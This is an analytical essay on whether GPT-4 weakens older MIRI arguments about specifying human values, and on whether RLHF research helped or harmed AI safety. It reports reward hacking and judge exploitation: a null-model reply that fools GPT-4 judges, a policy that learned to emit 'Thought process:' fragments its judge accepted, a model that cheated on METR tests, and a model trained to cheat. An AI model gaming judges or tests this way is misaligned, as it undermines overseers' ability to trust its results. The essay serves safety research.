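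A further objection is that a network can come to represent human values more simply without training becoming more likely to produce them as its goal. Suppose training favours goals that are short to express in terms of what the network already knows, and each extra bit halves a goal's starting odds. If it takes 60 bits to pick out what people value and 50 to pick out what raters approve of, the second goal starts out 1,024 times as likely. A better network might need only 30 and 20 bits, but the ratio would be the same. GPT-4 is evidence that what people value now takes fewer bits to pick out. Barnett's argument bears on what an AI will want only if the gap between the two goals has also shrunk, though he could fairly reply that he was only discussing what developers can now write down.

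### What the older texts support

Both sides appealed to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 2007. It describes a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. He asks for her to be far from the building's centre but forgets to say that he wants her alive and unhurt, and the device throws her out in an explosion.

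Barnett pointed to a passage in which Yudkowsky says that a long but finite message could describe all the judgments "you would make". An ordinary person can already make these judgments, so Barnett took the essay to require only human-level judgment. Bensinger replied that the device in the story does lack any command of language, but that the argument doesn't depend on this. Even if a good conversationalist were attached to the device, he said, someone would still have to get the right content into the device's goals.

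Barnett is right about the standard the essay sets, and Bensinger is right that it makes no prediction about AI's ability to understand. The essay's main point is about how much information a safe wish must contain. GPT-4 doesn't contradict this, since it stores an enormous amount of information. The essay also doesn't predict whether a network could easily learn that information from ordinary text.

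The 2014 research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein gives MIRI better support. They warned that a system can understand its operators' intentions without pursuing them, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Bensinger said in 2023. But they also treated writing those intentions down as a real difficulty, which supports Barnett's first premise. They proposed learning values from training data, which is broadly the kind of solution Barnett thinks has worked. Their definition of the value learning problem covers both learning what the operators prefer and acting on it, and much of the later confusion is already present in that definition.

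Barnett found stronger evidence in an Arbital page on "fully updated deference", which describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. The page says that having such a function "probably solves the whole problem", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that specification was always the minor part. However, GPT-4 takes a few paragraphs of text rather than a complete physical description, and whoever writes the text decides what to mention. If the description of a plan leaves out the flood, GPT-4 can approve the plan for the same reason that Mickey's scoring function did.

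Barnett also reread *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, an essay by Bensinger whose title people often used to summarize MIRI's position. In Barnett's reading, the genie pursues exactly the goal its programmers gave it and doesn't care what they meant. He saw this as a failure of specification, because the programmers succeeded in giving the genie a goal but chose the wrong one.

The most heated exchange was about a 2010 remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Yudkowsky had called the remark well said. Barnett took this as some support for the idea that MIRI expected language skills to come too late to be useful. Bensinger was baffled that anyone would treat a forecast about language as a belief about why alignment is hard. Another reader noted that, in context, the remark was about how quickly AI would advance from one ability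 to the other.

A later reviewer of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, however, argued that in 2007 people expected only a superintelligence to be able to extract human values into a convenient form, and thought it would be too dangerous to ask. GPT-4 can do this approximately and is too weak to take over the world. On this reading, MIRI never held that machines would fail to understand people, but it did expect that any machine able to explain human values would be too dangerous to question. Barnett's third step is most defensible in this form. The surprise is that the ability arrived before superintelligence, and it gives developers a tool that the older plans did not include.

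### Two meanings of "human values"

Another reader thought the two sides meant different things by "human values." Barnett and most commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do, while MIRI meant something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for much longer. GPT-4 can supply the first, as can almost any person. To supply the second, a system would have to come up with moral ideas that nobody has had yet, which this reader considered about as difficult as original science. The reader was also unsure whether the second meaning is coherent.

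Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* fits the diagnosis. He says that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases the future will contain and would need moral argument to decide them. If so, no set of labelled examples could settle what "good" covers, because the labellers don't know either.

Barnett accepted this as a description of the most ambitious goal, an AI that acts on humanity's behalf without supervision. But Yudkowsky had advised building a Task AGI first instead, a change Arbital describes as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One difficulty listed there is how to tell an AI to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other harm. An ordinary person's idea of harm is enough for most of that instruction, and GPT-4 has it. So the distinction between the two meanings explains only part of the disagreement, because Barnett's evidence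 is relevant to the more modest project, which MIRI itself preferred.

The second meaning also has difficulties, because people's values would change over the centuries even without AI. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the economist Robin Hanson suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares regard such changes as minor, perhaps because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. If he is right that culture matters more, what people would endorse after long reflection may depend heavily on how the reflection goes, and no amount of present-day text could determine it.

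Wentworth instead thought the difficulty was finding human values within a predictive model. He imagined a computer powerful enough to simulate the physics of the whole world. It could predict anything a person would say or decide, so the simulation would contain a full account of human values, under either meaning. But a programmer who wanted to make the computer optimize for those values would have to find them among the simulated atoms, and better predictions would not help with that.

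A critic called this a shift in the argument, because people around MIRI used to say that it would probably be good news if a faithful computer emulation of a kind person arrived before advanced AI. If one such person is good enough, the emulation can simply act, and nobody needs to locate human values inside it. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the emulation being faithful. In 2018 Yudkowsky was willing to trust an exact copy of Christiano but distrusted a copy that merely looked right to people, and GPT-4 is much closer to the second kind of copy.

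### What pretraining supplied and what feedback added

OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then used RLHF. Barnett's argument concerns the abilities that resulted from both stages, so it doesn't by itself show that the 2017 method was responsible for them.

Pretraining appears to have supplied nearly all the knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams as 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. These exams test knowledge and reasoning but very little moral judgment. Still, the model probably learned facts about ethics from the same source as facts about law.

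A rough calculation for the summarization project supports the same conclusion. Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model by taking a trained language model, adding one layer that outputs a score, and training it on 64,832 comparisons. Each choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so the comparisons provided at most about 8 kilobytes, or a few pages of plain text. That is far too little to define a good summary from scratch, so the comparisons must have worked mostly by selecting and adjusting concepts the network already had, as Wentworth had suggested in 2020.

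Pretraining weakens Yudkowsky's old argument that a few labelled examples of smiles fit a vast number of rules. The classical theorists usually imagined a system learning values from labelled scenes or observed choices. Language models were instead trained first on an enormous amount of text about all kinds of subjects, and only afterwards on labels. The labels still fit more than one rule, but the candidates no longer include every possible way of sorting pixels.

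RLHF mainly changed what the model does with its knowledge. In the InstructGPT project, labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue an ethical question with more questions or a fictional villain's opinion, whereas feedback trains it to answer. Barnett had insisted on distinguishing an AI that understands values from a function that someone can use. Roughly, pretraining accounts for the model's understanding of values, while RLHF and training on example answers made that understanding usable.

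The later stage can also distort judgment. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave language models and representative samples of Americans the same moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse if the researchers asked, for example, whether to refrain from something instead of whether to do it. After comparing models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, the researchers concluded that this training probably caused the biases. Ordinary people do not usually change sides because of how a question is phrased, so on such cases these models fell short of Barnett's second premise.

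### Language models as judges

Barnett's function now exists, at least as an engineering component, because developers do something close to calling GPT and asking it what's good. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a language model compare pairs of answers against a written list of principles, then used its choices instead of human ones to train a reward model for harmlessness. In GPT-4's own training, OpenAI gave GPT-4 written rubrics and rewarded the policy when GPT-4 judged that it had refused a harmful request or helped with an innocent one.

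People like GPT-4o's moral judgments on ordinary cases. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated its advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. Taken at face value, this goes beyond Barnett's claim of parity with an average person. But the ratings measure how good the advice seems, and training on human approval rewards a model for giving advice that seems good.

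Soares's objection was about optimization, and here the results are much worse. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested benchmarks in which GPT-4 picks the better of two answers. It describes a "null model" that gives the same reply to every question. The reply contains text that confuses the judge about where the answers begin and end. On one popular benchmark, its length-corrected win rate against a strong model's real answers was 86.5%. No human judge would make this mistake. However, the researchers designed the reply as an attack, and it exploited the format of the judge's instructions rather than any confusion about what is valuable.

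In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues reported a failure that arose by accident. They were training a policy by reinforcement learning, with a language model checking its answers against reference solutions. The training collapsed, and the policy began to write replies of fewer than 30 tokens, or word fragments, that contained only an opening such as "Thought process:" and no solution. The judge often marked these replies as correct. In further tests, several well-known models made the same error, sometimes when the reply was only a colon. The researchers nearly eliminated the errors by adding 20,000 answers to a judge's training data, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled wrong.

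Checking an answer against a known solution is far easier than deciding whether a plan would be good for people. A judge that checked normal answers well still failed when a policy trained against it, so good performance on ordinary moral questions is weak evidence about what happens under optimization. The repair supports Barnett's view, since he expected developers to fix such faults. They could fix this one because anyone who looks can see that a blank answer to a mathematics problem is wrong.

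Even a judge without such absurd faults may be inadequate. Suppose it approves every good plan and wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 bad ones. If half of a million plans are good, it approves 500,000 good plans and 500 bad ones, so an approved plan is almost certainly good. If only 1 plan in 100,000 is good, it approves 10 good plans and about 1,000 bad ones, so an approved plan has about a 1% chance of being good. The judge is right at least 99.9% of the time in both cases. Requests to a chatbot mostly resemble the first case, because there are many acceptable ways to write a letter, but a search for a plan to cure cancer quickly may resemble the second. A person with the same error rate would do no better, so Soares could agree that GPT-4 matches ordinary people and still deny that it had solved the problem he cared about.

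A year after his post, Barnett said he had been careless with his wording but had not changed his mind. He restated his main point in terms of behaviour, writing that people who worried about AI around 2015 expected it to pursue a slightly wrong goal rigidly and literally, whereas language models usually follow instructions as the user means them. His description of language models fits the assistants of that time well, but it fits some later agents less well. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol presumably understood that METR's testers wanted real solutions, but it still cheated.

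An experiment could test the disagreement between Barnett and Soares, though it couldn't settle what MIRI's researchers meant in 2007 or 2014. Researchers would fix a language model as the judge and have a more capable system search for plans that the judge rates highly. They would choose tasks in which some tempting plans have known serious flaws, so that whether a plan is flawed doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Ordinary people, and experts given plenty of time, would judge the same plans. Then the researchers would strengthen the search and repeat the comparison.

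If the model kept rejecting the flawed plans as reliably as the experts did, Barnett would have good reason to call it an adequate value function beyond conversation. If it began to accept plans that ordinary people reject, his second premise would fail as soon as anyone optimized against the model. The model and ordinary people might also both begin to accept flawed plans that the experts still rejected. In that case GPT-4's successors would match human judgment, as Barnett said, but Soares would be right that matching it is not enough.

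## Whether research on human feedback helped or hurt safety

RLHF makes AI systems more useful, and useful systems attract money and competitors. Some safety researchers therefore thought that even successful work on the method could do harm by bringing dangerous AI closer without making it safe.

In her March 2021 draft, Ajeya Cotra guessed that most MIRI researchers thought practising alignment on existing models was unpromising or harmful, but she withdrew the guess after Yudkowsky objected. She had supposed they were partly worried that a system might behave well in training and turn on people later, though she admitted she did not fully understand their thinking. Yudkowsky wrote that if Open Philanthropy failed to fund a proposal for such research as good as the summarization work, he would write to other funders or possibly have MIRI fund it.

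In the discussion of the published version, Cotra doubted that people motivated by profit were doing much work on human feedback, because "it doesn't seem that profitable yet".

### From a research method to a product

A year later OpenAI described InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The company hired about 40 contractors, who worked mostly on requests that customers had typed into its website. The training had the same stages as the summarization project. GPT-3 first learned to imitate the contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the reward model learned from their rankings of the language model's answers to 33,000 prompts.

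The contractors preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, and they preferred the largest one 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should use only the information supplied, the share with invented facts fell from 41% to 21%. Ouyang and colleagues presented this as alignment research, but said they had aligned the model with their contractors and themselves, not with human values in general. The training also gave OpenAI a better product to sell.

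ChatGPT followed in November 2022. John Schulman, who led its creation, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that his team started from GPT-3.5, a stronger model that had finished training early that year. Schulman thought the chat format helped because labellers found it hard to say how to continue a text "helpfully", but had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should talk. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

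### Why safety researchers had worked on it

In 2022 Cotra published a post arguing that training on human feedback alone would probably end in an AI takeover. A reader asked why safety-minded people worked on the method at all. Cotra answered that it was at least better than training on automatic rewards, such as winning games, and hoping the system would become helpful. Cotra added that more ambitious schemes, such as recursive reward modeling and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, depend on first getting training on human feedback to work, and that anyone who proposes a better method needs a realistic baseline to compare it with.

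She added that many of these researchers, "certainly including Paul" Christiano, agreed that pure human feedback was likely to lead to takeover. By then she thought safety researchers should not spend much more time refining it.

Two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano (2023) gave his own account in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He wrote that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered training on expensive human judgments impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems, namely the difficulty of judging an AI's actions and the danger of deception. He wanted to get the simple version working so that others would help fix it. He also thought that much of the older alignment research mattered only if learning from people took too much data, and that it was worth finding out whether it did.

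### The charge of acceleration

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he credited RLHF with most of its success. He also said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and recalled that Christiano had thought such a large effect unlikely.

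Christiano replied that ChatGPT had mainly shown the public what language models could already do, and that people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Habryka then put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted that and guessed that the increase would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought it forward by a few days.

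None of these figures comes from a measurement. They also leave out the number of companies involved, which was Habryka's main worry apart from speed. He expected regulation to be much harder once Google and Microsoft had both committed to AI.

Another commenter argued to Christiano that his work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that a harmful effect still has to be weighed against the good ones. He was right about the logic, because if safety researchers brought the method forward by two years, they brought forward both the products and any safety research that depends on it.

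The reply limits what defenders of RLHF can claim, because they cannot take credit for a head start on safety and also say that companies would have had the method just as soon without them. Cotra had guessed in 2021 that work of this kind would come a couple of years later without a push from people worried about AI risk. Christiano avoided the contradiction by holding that his group had developed RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that companies would have developed it once it did. The dates fit his first claim, since the 2017 paper appeared more than five years before ChatGPT. But companies still save development time if a method is ready when they want it.

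Casper and colleagues, who published a survey of RLHF's limitations later in 2023, took an unfavorable view of its balance between capabilities and safety. In *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a summary of the survey, they wrote that the method had undergone a "capabilities capture", meaning that its effect on what AI can do had become more prominent than its effect on safety.

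### The charge of false reassurance

Critics thought that RLHF mostly made systems look safe without making them safe, which made faster progress more worrying. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, which Charbel-Raphaël Segerie assembled in early 2023, quotes the complaint that RLHF does whatever "makes you hit the 'approve' button", even if that means deceiving you. Researchers and governments might then relax because the visible problems had gone.

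Christiano agreed that some bad outputs look fine. But he wrote that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train a model with a weak overseer and have a stronger overseer check the results. He thought RLHF made realistic examples of such failures easier to produce and study. He also did not believe that companies without RLHF would have looked for deeper solutions, since they had plenty of cruder ways to hide the same faults.

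Later evidence partly supports both sides. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment with a model that had learned to cheat, ordinary RLHF restored good behaviour in conversations but not on longer independent tasks. A company that tested only conversations would have wrongly concluded that RLHF had fixed the model, as the critics feared. But the researchers discovered this by deliberately producing the failure and studying it, which is the use Christiano had in mind for this kind of research. The research on sycophancy was possible for a similar reason.

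### Shlegeris's separate questions

Some of the disagreement arose because people used "RLHF" to mean different things. Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022) took the questions separately. One was whether developers could safely build a very powerful AI with feedback from unaided humans. Shlegeris thought this would probably go badly, for the familiar reasons of raters' errors and deceptive alignment.

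He gave a different answer about the broader practice of training on an overseer's judgments, where the overseer may have AI assistance and other people search for inputs that make the model misbehave. He expected most good alignment plans to include such training, but compared it to backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, which nobody would call an alignment plan.

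Shlegeris thought the first RLHF papers had produced some value. He also found it "quite plausible" that RLHF work had noticeably sped up AI development, which he said was probably bad. He generally didn't recommend further work on making the method more efficient. He expected superficially aligned models to fool some researchers and policymakers, but thought a boycott by safety researchers would hardly have helped, because a little RLHF is enough to produce such models.

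David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, complained that Shlegeris had stated his most important claim, that research on schemes built from RLHF was promising, without arguing for it directly. That claim was controversial, whereas few people doubted that RLHF was insufficient alone or might be useful somewhere.

Dalrymple also thought it would be safer to make models useful by generating many answers and filtering them. In ordinary text, an answer that looks well reasoned often is. He argued that filtering preserves this correlation, whereas reinforcement learning breaks it by training the model to make its answers look well reasoned. Shlegeris answered that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, at its theoretical optimum, only reweights the original model's answers. He saw no general reason for this to be worse than filtering.

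The commenter LawrenceC gave a case in which a KL penalty does worse than keeping only high-scoring sentences. Suppose a model can write a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. If all are equally likely at first, keeping only sentences that score above 99 returns the misscored one about once in 10,000 times. Training with a KL penalty instead multiplies each sentence's probability by a factor proportional to exp(*r*/β), where *r* is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 5,000, the misscored sentence makes up 99.8% of the output. Raising β to about 7,240 cuts its share to half, but the best ordinary sentence is then only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so the training has achieved almost nothing.

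LawrenceC noted that capping the scores would remove this problem. The example therefore shows that the choice of method matters when a reward model makes enormous errors, the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues later analysed. It does not show that filtering is safe, since Gao and colleagues had already found that keeping the best of many answers also leads to overoptimization.

Shlegeris also argued that RLHF might improve safety, because it may let developers reach a given level of usefulness with a less capable, and therefore less dangerous, model than careful prompting would require. The small InstructGPT is an example, though OpenAI also applied the method to its largest models.

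### How much of ChatGPT depended on RLHF

The InstructGPT experiments allow a rough estimate of what each step contributed. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a preference rate *p* into a gap between two scores, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| Comparison | Preference rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT over GPT-3 | 85% | 1.7 |
| InstructGPT over GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | 71% | 0.9 |
| InstructGPT over a model trained only on contractors' answers | 73% | 1.0 |
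| That model over GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 70% | 0.9 |

Putting a few examples in GPT-3's prompt closed about half the gap. Going from imitating contractors to full RLHF brought a real improvement of about 1.0, but replacing FLAN's tasks with answers to real customers' requests brought nearly as much without a reward model. The gaps don't add up exactly, because preferences between models need not fit a single scale.

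These figures come from a slightly earlier generation of models. Commenters on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* tried to isolate the effect in GPT-3.5 by comparing two versions that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and had trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano called the difference modest and thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues. Another commenter thought the free and convenient chat window explained most of the excitement. OpenAI may also have changed the data between the two versions, which would confound the comparison. Both versions used human ratings, so the comparison measures the value of the reward model and the reinforcement learning, not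 the value of human feedback.

Habryka pointed instead to Bing's chatbot, Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards users in February 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and Habryka called it economically unviable. But another commenter noticed that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

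Schulman, whose account is the best informed, told Patel that someone outside OpenAI with permission to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. It would have taken several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, which he said "looks a bit more like RL". So something close to ChatGPT could have been built with a different algorithm, but probably not without people judging the model's own outputs.

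Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains why, drawing on a talk by Schulman. Training a model to imitate human answers can teach it to invent facts, because those answers may contain facts the model never learned. If people instead rate the model's own answers, they can give lower ratings for invented facts and higher ratings for admitting ignorance. Goldberg concludes that models like ChatGPT require reinforcement learning. Schulman's remark about edited outputs suggests a weaker conclusion, since people can also correct invented facts by editing the model's answers.

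Six months after ChatGPT, other researchers removed the reward model as well. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several such methods, of which the best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), by Rafailov and colleagues. DPO starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)$$

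where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The policy's own probabilities now play the part of the reward, so developers can train it directly on comparisons. If β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of B, the policy in effect predicts that people prefer A two times out of three. This is much simpler than the procedure behind InstructGPT, but its inventors derived it from RLHF's own equations.

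### How soon others would have built it

Christiano thought Schulman's team would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him, because Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3. Schulman confirmed to Patel that GPT-3 had changed what he and his team worked on. But they made that change inside OpenAI, which already had a working method and people who knew how to use it. Habryka observed that Anthropic was the only other company with its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. That makes it hard to say what an organization without safety researchers would have done. Google had built chatbots by then, but Schulman remembered them more as entertaining characters than as practical assistants.

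The alternatives were therefore close once strong models existed, and a delay of many years seems unlikely. A delay of months, or of the couple of years Cotra had guessed, is harder to rule out.

### What the head start made possible

Christiano and Cotra had defended RLHF largely as a foundation for better methods, and researchers did build on it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, still used a reward model. OpenAI's safety team trained models to write critiques that help people find faults in an answer, which Cotra described as a step towards debate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), observed that the leading companies' plans for superhuman AI amounted to improved versions of RLHF. He criticized these plans because people will not be able to supervise such systems reliably, and he doubted that the improvements would be enough.

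In 2017 Christiano hoped to have a first version of amplification running on language models by the end of 2018, but he later wrote that his schedule had been too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He had also expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. In the comments on his retrospective, he admitted that he had been wrong about the necessary size by about two orders of magnitude.

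Christiano thought the most compelling argument against the value of his work was that the follow-up methods might need much larger models. In that case, safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on problems that smaller models could help with. He still thought the work had been worth doing. He added that a stronger case could be made that safety-minded researchers at OpenAI had done harm by helping to train large language models in the first place.
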